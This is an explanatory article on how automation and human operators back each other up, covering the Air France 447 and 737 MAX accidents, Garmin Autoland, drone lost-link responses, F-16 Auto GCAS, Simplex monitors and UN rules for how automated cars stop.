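The assumption that pilots would step in within seconds also explains how Boeing could rely on a single sensor. Because the analysis counted on the pilot as the backup, it did not class the failure as catastrophic, and the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply. The certification of the A330 had relied on pilots in a similar way. It rated the loss of airspeed information as "major", and the BEA concluded that the crew's behaviour on Air France 447 did not match the assumptions behind that rating.

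The pilots in the two MAX crashes faced a harder situation than the one Boeing had tested. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In Boeing's simulator trials, the tail moved without warning, but nothing else went wrong. In a real aircraft, a false angle reading also upsets other systems. The Lion Air captain's control column shook from lift-off onwards to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and messages appeared that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not lead the crews to perform the right procedure immediately. In addition, nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed.

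As with the A330, one crew had already survived the same failure, in this case on the aircraft's previous flight, the evening before. With an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail with a hand wheel and flew on to Jakarta. They reported the defect incompletely, and mechanics did not fix it.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew had more information, because Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin after the first crash, but switching off the motor did not save them. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, they used the same switches but could not move the tail by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed hard on it. The motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The standard response to the failure therefore worked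 early on but may not have worked a few minutes later.

The redesigned MCAS reads both sensors. Air101 (2019) reported that the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress MCAS cannot operate if the sensors' readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Boeing says MCAS will act only once in response to a false reading, and never too strongly for the pilot to override with the control column.

This comparison makes MCAS fail-passive, like a landing system with two autopilots. When the sensors disagree, MCAS stops and leaves the flying to the pilot. Losing it matters little, because airliners rarely fly at the steep angles for which Boeing designed it. But the comparison would not catch two sensors that were wrong by the same amount, which is unlikely but plausible. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed when its crew tried to demonstrate its stall protection, which could not work because several angle-of-attack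 sensors were stuck.

### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the pilots' predicament a quarter of a century before Air France 447. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which was mainly about industrial plants, argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

Bainbridge argued that the designer regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is likely to include the hardest situations. The rest of the time, the operator watches a machine that seldom fails. People are bad at this, and she cited research in which even motivated observers could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened.

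When the machine fails, the operator needs practised manual skills and a good knowledge of the process, both of which fade without use. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing, which takes time to absorb. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators came in at least 15 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do before an emergency. She added that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned the work by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training because they so rarely need a person to step in.

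The copilot who was flying Air France 447 fits the description closely. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he had flown by hand for five minutes at each, that would be less than three hours, or under 1% of the time. This estimate is generous, because the pilots take turns. None of those minutes would have been at 35,000 feet, where the autopilot normally does the flying. The BEA found that neither copilot had received any training in flying by hand at high altitude. This differs slightly from the problem people usually take from Bainbridge, that skills decay without use, because the copilot had never had a chance to learn to fly by hand at that height.

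Manual flying skills also decay, some more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, in routine and abnormal conditions. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

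The study tested only 16 pilots in a comfortable simulator, so it cannot settle the matter, and the link with mind-wandering is only a correlation. A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), was less encouraging about manual skill. In it, 126 airline pilots flew a simulated approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups may differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if control skills also fade, perhaps more slowly or to a level that is still adequate on an ordinary day.

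Both kinds of skill failed on Air France 447. The pilot moved the stick far too much for the thin air, but a crew that had recognised the false airspeed could have recovered, as the TAM pilots did from their own excessive stick movements. The Air France crew's failure to understand what had happened did more harm, and it is the kind of failure one would expect from Casner and colleagues' results.

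MCAS illustrates another of Bainbridge's points, that the designer's mistakes can be a major source of trouble. The Lion Air pilots lost control while fighting a system they had never heard of, not because long reliance on it had weakened their skills.

### Has automation made flying safer?

Flying became far safer as cockpits became more automated, which is the obvious reply to Bainbridge. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed was about 1 in 350,000 boardings in the decade from 1968 and about 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, almost 40 times lower. The later period includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, radar, air traffic control and training also contributed, but it would be hard to argue from these figures that automation has done harm overall.

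Pilots also misread false airspeeds before such automation existed. In December 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727, who had learned on aircraft with far less automation, left the Pitot probe heating off, and ice blocked the probes during the climb from New York. The instruments showed a very high speed, so the pilots raised the nose to slow down. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, they mistook this for the buffeting of an aircraft flying too fast. The aircraft stalled near 25,000 feet and spiralled into the ground.

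The safety record and Bainbridge's argument are compatible, as some invented figures show. Suppose that without automation pilots have to deal with a dangerous situation on one flight in 1,000, and fail once in 10,000 attempts. With automation they have to do so on only one flight in 100,000, but for lack of practice they fail once in 1,000:

| Invented figures | Pilots must step in | They then fail | Crashes |
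|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 1 flight in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million flights |
| Much automation | 1 flight in 100,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million flights |

Pilots in the second row are ten times as likely to fail when they step in, as Bainbridge feared, yet their passengers are ten times as safe. The remaining accidents will look like pilot failures, but removing the pilots for that reason would also remove their many successful interventions, including those of the 13 crews. Most such interventions never make the news.

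In this example, if pilots' failure rate rose to one in ten, the aircraft with more automation would be more dangerous, crashing once in every million flights. Designers therefore need some idea of how well people perform when they have to take over, and the MAX shows how dangerous it can be to assume this instead of testing it.

### Training since 2009

The Air France copilots had encountered the stall warning during basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, when they were expecting it. A few months before the accident, they had also practised flying with unreliable airspeed, but at low altitude and without any of the messages that later filled the screen on the accident flight. During the exercise, the crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the nose angle and thrust. Pilots told the investigators that the exercise caused little or no surprise.

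In its interim and final reports, the BEA recommended that European regulators require pilots to regularly practice recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude, and to do exercises in each of the control laws. It also wanted training to include surprise. Simulators of the time could not accurately reproduce a full stall because manufacturers had supplied data only for the conditions in which the aircraft was meant to fly.

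Regulators have since adopted much of this. The FAA issued a rule in 2013, after a Colgan Air turboprop had stalled and crashed near Buffalo in February 2009. It requires US airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and extreme attitudes, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. The FAA also tightened its standards for the simulators used in this training. European airlines have had to include such training since 2016. Since December 2019, new airline pilots in Europe have also had to complete at least three hours of it in a real aircraft, where they feel the forces that a simulator cannot produce.

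The stall recovery technique has also changed. Many pilots had learned to respond to a stall warning with full thrust and to lose as little height as possible, which makes sense just after take-off. The Air France pilot selected full thrust and held the nose up at roughly the angle his airline's procedure gave for a stall warning at take-off. Crews now learn to lower the nose first, at any height, and accept the loss of altitude.

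Boeing originally persuaded the FAA that pilots who already flew the older 737 needed only a short computer course to fly the 737 MAX. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator sessions that included a false activation of MCAS.

The effect of the new training is hard to measure because accidents of this kind were already rare. The thinking skills that gave the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study the most trouble are also harder to drill than a stall recovery. Airbus and Air France managers told the BEA that surprise is hard to create in a simulator because pilots soon tell one another what the scenarios contain. An instructor can change the failure and its timing, but pilots still know that something will go wrong.

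## When automation takes over from an absent pilot

In the Air France 447 and 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were the backup for the automation. Engineers have also built systems that back up the pilot, taking over when the pilot has collapsed, lost the radio link or failed to notice the ground. Unlike a human backup, such a system does not lose its skills through lack of practice, but it needs a way to detect that the pilot is no longer in control, because an unconscious person cannot ask for help.

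### Garmin Autoland

In October 1999 a Learjet flew across the United States for nearly four hours while its pilots did not answer the radio, then crashed in South Dakota. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The cabin had lost pressure and the pilots had not received enough oxygen, but investigators could not establish why. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the accident inspired the avionics manufacturer Garmin to develop Autoland, which can fly a light aircraft to an airport and land it without help from anyone on board.

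The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on a single-engine turboprop. Walsh (2026) reported in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, including piston aircraft and twin-engine business jets.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes three situations in which it also starts automatically: the pilot has done nothing for a long time, the aircraft has flown so erratically that the autopilot had to level it, or the cabin has lost pressure. After a loss of pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode acts first. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, where the air is thicker. If nobody has switched it off by then, Autoland starts.

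Autoland delays taking control in case someone has set it off by accident. The delay is at most ten seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic start. A pilot can also cancel Autoland at any time after that with the autopilot disconnect button.

Autoland then sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code, broadcasts a Mayday call and usually flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this gives air traffic controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way. Meanwhile the software looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within fuel range if that is shorter. It ranks the candidates by runway length, wind, weather and other factors, and prefers airports with a control tower. It considers only runways with a published satellite-guided approach, and is unlikely to pick an airport that handles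 more than 15 million passengers a year.

Every five minutes, a synthetic voice on the emergency frequency gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes left until landing. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, it also broadcasts every 90 seconds on the airport's frequency. Satellite positioning and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, guide the touchdown. The aircraft brakes to a stop on the centreline, and on many models the engine shuts down. The people on board are then safe, but the aircraft blocks the runway, and the voice warns other traffic that it is closed.

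The broadcasts matter because Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, so keeping clear is entirely up to controllers and other pilots. It does not react to collision alerts or follow controllers' instructions, and it may land against the flow of traffic. It will not go around if a vehicle is standing on the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft keeps flying straight until the signal returns.

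Autoland also has less spare equipment than the systems that land airliners in fog. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would have put Autoland out of reach for much of the light aircraft market. Garmin argued that a flight whose pilot has collapsed is likely to end badly anyway, and regulators largely agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which requirements regulators relaxed.

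The argument is sound, but only for the emergency Garmin had in mind. Suppose Autoland crashes once in 100 emergencies:

| Invented figures | Crashes without Autoland | Crashes with Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot unconscious, passengers cannot fly | 90 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Pilots able to fly | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Autoland prevents nearly all the crashes in the first row, but the same equipment makes a crash a hundred times as likely in the second. Alert pilots could narrow that gap by watching Autoland and stepping in, if they knew what to watch for.

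### The Colorado landing

On 20 December 2025 a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. Both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the pilots left them on.

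Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, which was already the crew's destination, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. Garmin called this the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

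The operator said the crew made their decision because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also pointed to the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems, which meant the pilots could not keep the parts they wanted, such as the route to the airport, and take back the rest. The pilots monitored the flight and, the operator says, were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

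For most of the approach, people on the ground wrongly believed that the pilot was incapacitated. The synthetic voice kept reporting "pilot incapacitation" because Autoland has no message for a crew that is conscious and has chosen to leave it on. Another pilot in the area told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency and then go quiet. In a recording made by a pilot flying nearby, one of the crew explains that they could talk only on that frequency. ABC News first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, based on the automated audio. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) corrected this.

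The crew may also have lacked information they needed to supervise the landing. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though pilots may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. According to The Air Current, the supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot go around. A pilot who did not know this might have waited for the aircraft to climb away from a blocked runway. The Air Current also judged that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong.

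King Air Magazine's *He Says, She Says* asks whether this was "a real save", which is a reasonable question because two conscious pilots with oxygen would probably have landed safely themselves. The flight does show that Autoland can complete a descent and landing in real icing and cloud, which test flights could only suggest. According to Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026), it was still the only recorded activation outside testing as of October 2026, so nobody can yet calculate a success rate.

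The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to open one. Neither seems to have published any findings since. In June 2026 a Garmin spokeswoman said the system had performed as expected and the company was learning from the event, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

### Drones that lose their radio link

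A drone can lose its pilot at any moment because the radio link between them fails, as can a car that depends on remote staff. The operator therefore programs a response before take-off, and the drone's autopilot starts it when no signal has arrived for a set time. The choice is usually among these:

| Response | When it works well | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The link is likely to return soon | The drone uses up its fuel or battery |
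| Climb | A hill or building is blocking the signal | The drone enters airspace that other aircraft are using |
| Return home | The way back is clear | A mast or a headwind lies in between |
| Continue the route | Controllers have already cleared the route | The drone flies further from its pilot |
| Land at once | There is open ground below | There are people, traffic or water below |
| End the flight, by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute | The drone is about to leave its permitted area | The wreckage lands on someone |

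Operators often chain several of these. A drone might circle for two minutes, climb, and then go home if the link is still down.

A drone that tries to return home after losing its control link can fail to get there for ordinary reasons, such as wind. For example, a small drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air, with a 10 m/s tailwind on the way out, covers 3 km in two minutes. On the way back it makes only 5 m/s over the ground, so the same 3 km takes ten minutes. If the battery has eight minutes left when the link fails, the drone will come down short of home. The best response to a lost link can change during a flight, so the operator has to update the programmed response while the link still works.

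Air traffic controllers need to know the programmed response in advance. They cannot give instructions to a drone that has lost its link, so they can only move other aircraft, and to do that they need to know the drone's route, its height and how long it will circle. In the United States, a large drone that loses its link sets its transponder to 7400, a code reserved for this failure, but controllers cannot tell from the code where the drone will go next.

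A plan that everyone knows still fails if the drone doesn't follow it. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as programmed, and it flew into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

In another case, the drone's programmed response to a lost link created the hazard. In September 2016, an unmanned helicopter was flying off a beach at Ballina, Australia, when its data link failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the helicopter's stored home position was wrong and lay far to the north, in the Coral Sea. The helicopter headed there and was never found. Without the stored response, it might have come down near the beach, which could have been worse for swimmers but would at least have been within the area its crew was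 watching.

The wrong home position was a latent fault that did not affect the flight while the link worked. An operator can easily catch such an error by displaying the home position and its distance from the drone on a map before every take-off.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. Since 2014, many US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) to prevent this. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it.

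The system stores a map of the terrain and repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When the predicted recovery would clear the ground by less than a set margin, the autopilot carries it out. Until then, the pilot notices nothing.

The height this takes depends on speed and dive angle. Roughly one of the five g only offsets the aircraft's weight, which leaves four to bend its path upwards:

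**height lost ≈ speed² ÷ (4 × 9.8) × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)**

At 250 m/s, an aircraft loses about 210 metres pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 800 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive, not counting any altitude lost while first rolling level. A system that always triggered at 800 metres would interrupt a pilot in a 30-degree dive nearly 600 metres higher than necessary.

That would be a serious fault in a fighter, whose pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. The developers ranked their requirements so that doing no harm came first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding the collision third. A system that took over too often would disrupt attacks and training, and pilots would switch it off and lose its protection.

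Waiting also helps Auto GCAS detect an absent pilot. The system has no sensor for consciousness or attention, but an alert and able pilot would nearly always have pulled up earlier, so a dive that continues to the last moment is good evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. Autoland's designers had weaker evidence to work with. Low cabin pressure suggests that the pilots may have passed out, but in Colorado they were still conscious.

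A cockpit video that Aviation Week published in 2016 shows Auto GCAS saving an F-16 over Arizona. The student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft went into a steep dive from about 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS began to pull the aircraft out of the dive below 9,000 feet, at more than 600 knots, and the student regained consciousness at about the same time. The aircraft levelled off a little above 4,000 feet.

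The pilot can override Auto GCAS throughout the recovery, and the system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. It has held the controls for a few seconds and has not changed the route, the radio or the landing gear, so the pilot has little to catch up on. If the pilot stays unconscious, Auto GCAS can repeat the recovery but cannot land the aircraft.

By mid-2019 the official count was eight pilots and seven aircraft saved, and later counts have passed ten pilots. These saves are more convincing than most claims of prevented accidents, because the flight data show an aircraft seconds from the ground with nobody pulling up. The count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent.

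### A simple controller and a monitor

Auto GCAS is an example of a general design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify fully, a simpler controller that engineers have tested thoroughly, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when danger is near. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight control laws with simpler ones based on those of the older 747.

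The standards body ASTM describes a version of this for aircraft, called run-time assurance, in its standard F3269. It allows the complex controller to be something nobody knows how to certify, such as a neural network, as long as the monitor, the switch and the recovery function meet the stricter requirements. In Auto GCAS and Autoland, a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller.

The monitor's task is to keep the machine in states from which the simple controller can still rescue it. Imagine a drone flying at 20 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area, with a simple controller that can brake at 4 m/s². It needs this distance to stop:

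**20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 m**

Switching at 50 metres would be too late if the monitor checks only every half second. Just after a check, the complex controller might accelerate at 4 m/s² until the next one. The drone would cover 10.5 metres in that time and reach 22 m/s, from which it needs 60.5 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch when 71 metres remain. The allowance works like the seconds of travel at V1 that regulators add to an airliner's stopping distance.

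A larger allowance makes a rescue more certain but interrupts the complex controller more often when nothing is wrong. No setting helps if the danger becomes detectable only after the simple controller has lost the ability to recover:

| | What the monitor checks | When the backup comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Autoland | The pilot's inputs, erratic flight, cabin pressure | The fuel has run out or the flight controls have jammed |
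| Drone with a lost link | Time since the last signal | The battery cannot power the programmed response |
| Auto GCAS | The predicted recovery path against a terrain map | The aircraft no longer has the height to pull up |

The monitor can also respond only to what it measures. Auto GCAS cannot avoid a hill that is missing from its map. According to the FAA, Autoland checks whether the pilot responds after an emergency descent and takes over if not. A pilot who is confused from lack of oxygen might press a button, and Autoland would then leave control with someone unable to fly the aircraft.

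## Rules for stopping an automated car safely

As with Autoland, the person who should take over from an automated car on a motorway may be asleep or ill. Stopping a car is easier than landing an aircraft, but nobody clears the road for it. Standards bodies and governments have spent more than a decade defining a good stop. Their rules are exact about timing and braking, but much less exact about where the car should end up.

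### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. A level 3 car drives itself within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its ODD, and a level 5 car could drive wherever a person could.

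The level of automation determines who is responsible for the fallback. At level 3, the person is responsible and can either drive on or stop the car. At levels 4 and 5, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this condition by its purpose, which is to reduce the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should ...".

J3016 adds that the minimal risk condition will vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, considers this wording circular. If the condition is whatever stop the system can still manage, any system that can stop will always reach it. A car that could only brake in its own lane would then count as level 4, and no car would count as level 3. Yet the standard example of a level 3 car is one that stops when its driver fails to respond but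 does not reliably reach the shoulder.

Smith's remedy is to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best stop that the car can reach in its present state. The "expected" condition is the stop it should reach given the state of the road and of the rest of the vehicle, assuming that the automated driving system itself works properly. He gives three examples:

| What happens | Attainable stop | Expected stop |
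|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane |
| A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road | In the lane | In the lane |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder |

After the deer strike, the wheels, brakes and steering still work, and the shoulder is still there. The automated system has therefore failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best remaining option. Smith does not treat this as proof of bad design, since every system fails sometimes. But a manufacturer could no longer lower the standard by fitting less equipment. A car without an adequate backup power supply would be held to the same standard after a power cut, even though it could do less.

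The proposal depends on distinguishing the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which Smith admits is hard. He asks whether the part that applies the brakes belongs to the driving system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car has the same part. Such cases will cause arguments, but the distinction seems worth having for the clear cases alone, such as a broken lidar, which is a fault in the driving system, and a flat tyre, which is a fault in the rest of the vehicle.

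The definitions also differ in the harm they cover. J3016 mentions only the risk of a crash, while BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) refers to a collision "or other loss", which could include delaying an ambulance.

### Types of stop and how to rank them

The international standard ISO 23793-1:2024 covers two simple types of manoeuvre for bringing the car to a stop. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay within the lane. A straight stop is less demanding for a damaged car, because it needs neither working steering nor a view of the lane markings.

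How much is lost without steering depends heavily on speed. Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² on a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1 km. If it carries straight on, it drifts sideways from its lane by roughly this much:

**drift ≈ braking distance² ÷ (2 × radius)**

The car needs 35 m to stop from 60 km/h and drifts about 0.6 m, so it may still be in its lane. From 130 km/h it needs 163 m and drifts about 13 m, more than three lane widths. Stopping in a straight line is therefore a reasonable last resort in a traffic jam, but it is dangerous at full motorway speed unless the road is straight.

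Stopping outside the traffic takes more equipment, because the car has to detect what is beside and behind it, so several authors have proposed a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions. Smith suggested one that ranges from stopping in place, through stopping on a narrow or wide shoulder, to stopping in a car park or in front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a car needs such a hierarchy because its systems can degrade in many different ways. If engineers have specified only one kind of stop, a fault that makes that stop impossible leaves the car with no fallback.

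A hierarchy might look like this for a motorway car:

| Where the car stops | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| A car park or depot | Almost everything, for as long as the drive takes |
| The hard shoulder | Steering, and sensors to the front, side and rear |
| Its own lane | Steering, a view ahead and a view of the lane |
| Straight ahead, wherever that leads | Brakes |

The same paper also uses the minimal risk condition to keep the car inside its ODD. Engineers' safety arguments usually cover only driving within those limits, so they are incomplete if the car can drift outside them. A car that can always stop before it reaches the limits avoids this problem.

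No fixed ranking will suit every case. Stopping in lane in a stationary traffic jam may be safer than crossing two lanes to reach a shoulder that motorcycles are using, and a passenger with chest pains is better off if the car continues to the hospital. A ranking is probably most useful as a default that the car departs from when another option clearly has a lower total risk.

### UN Regulation No. 157, step by step

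*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical requirements for how a car stops. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system is responsible for the driving while it is active, but the driver must be able to take over. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h, and an amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h.

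The car must check that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown availability within the last 30 seconds. These can be signs such as blinking, a conscious head movement or a touch of the controls. If the signs are missing, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning. If the driver has not reacted after 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, a signal asking the driver to take control. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a transition demand.

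These checks are stricter than Autoland's, which can wait a long time for a pilot to act. Even so, a car going 130 km/h could travel more than 2 km before stopping if the driver loses consciousness just after passing the test and the manufacturer uses the full time allowed at each stage. The car would drive for 30 seconds before detecting the problem, warn for 15, demand a takeover for 10 and brake for about 9, a total of about 64 seconds. The system drives normally for most of that distance, so the delay is less alarming than it sounds.

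The car must also issue a transition demand before a planned event that it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, and as soon as it detects an unplanned one, such as bad weather or missing lane markings. A failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation triggers an immediate demand. The car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and stops any film or game on its own screens. Within 4 seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary.

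During this phase the car keeps driving. The driver can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The system may also switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and the car has confirmed that they are paying attention, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

When the system switches off, it must not hand over to a less capable system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Apart from emergency functions such as automatic braking, only a temporary steering aid that fades out may remain. A driver who has taken over therefore doesn't need to work out how much the car is still doing, which avoids some of the trouble that Airbus crews have with control laws.

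If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. The 10 seconds are a legal minimum and a poor guide to how long drivers need to take over well. During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It may exceed this very briefly, for instance to get the driver's attention with a jolt.

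At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car covers this distance before it starts to brake:

**36.1 × 10 = 361 m**

The braking then takes 36.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 9 seconds and this distance:

**36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m**

The whole process takes about 524 m and 19 seconds. At the original speed limit it is much shorter:

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds at constant speed | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m in 4 seconds | 163 m in 9 seconds |
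| Total | About 200 m in 14 seconds | About 524 m in 19 seconds |

At 130 km/h, the car covers two-thirds of the stopping distance before the manoeuvre begins. It may slow down during the transition phase if safe operation requires it, and even gentle slowing at 1 m/s² reduces the total to about 396 m.

For a planned event, the car must allow for the whole distance so that it can stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the demand would come at least 524 m before the end of the motorway. An unplanned event may leave less room. If the car detects a blocked lane 300 m ahead, it cannot continue at full speed for 10 seconds. The duty to avoid a collision continues throughout, and the car may brake to a standstill during the transition phase if something is in its way. When a collision is imminent, it can brake as hard as it is able.

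The 10-second wait also does not apply after a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake fault or a burst tyre. The car may then start stopping immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe. A single failed sensor normally does not. The drafters acknowledge that a car with a severe failure may no longer be able to meet their requirements, and ask only that it aim to transfer control safely to the driver.

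### Why faster cars must be able to change lanes

The regulation is much less exact about where to stop. The car must stop in the area that offers the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". The options include the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane, where it stops if it cannot change lanes.

Manufacturers may set a maximum speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The drafters give no reason in the text, but a plausible one is that stopping in the lane is often tolerable in slow traffic and rarely so in fast traffic. On a motorway, a car that drives itself at up to 60 km/h will mostly do so in congestion, where the traffic behind is also slow. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², avoiding a stationary car takes about 45 m at 60 km/h and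 about 147 m at 130 km/h. A collision at full speed would involve 4.7 times as much energy at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h.

Changing lanes has its own risks, but the regulation's drafters evidently thought it worth inconveniencing another driver more than usual to get a failing car out of the way. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s². During a minimal risk manoeuvre, it should aim not to make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². It may also leave a gap of half a second instead of the usual one second if it is moving to the shoulder or a slower lane.

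The car should also give other drivers notice. It waits at least 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins before changing lanes, unless the shoulder is about to end or the car can move over as safely as in an ordinary lane change. Its hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts, but the indicator replaces them during a lane change, because flashing both sides would hide which way the car is going. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the line.

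A car with the ability to change lanes may be unable to use it when it has to stop. The fault that triggers the stop may have disabled the rear sensors, or the next lane may be full. A car that meets the rule can therefore still end up stationary in fast traffic, like the one that hit the deer in Smith's example.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver must switch the engine off and on again before reactivating the system. This prevents a driver who slept through the warnings from resuming the journey just by pressing a button. These rules are written for cars with a driver, so a driverless taxi needs another way to start moving again.

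### The rules of 2026

Two newer sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, cover driverless taxis and many other vehicles. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

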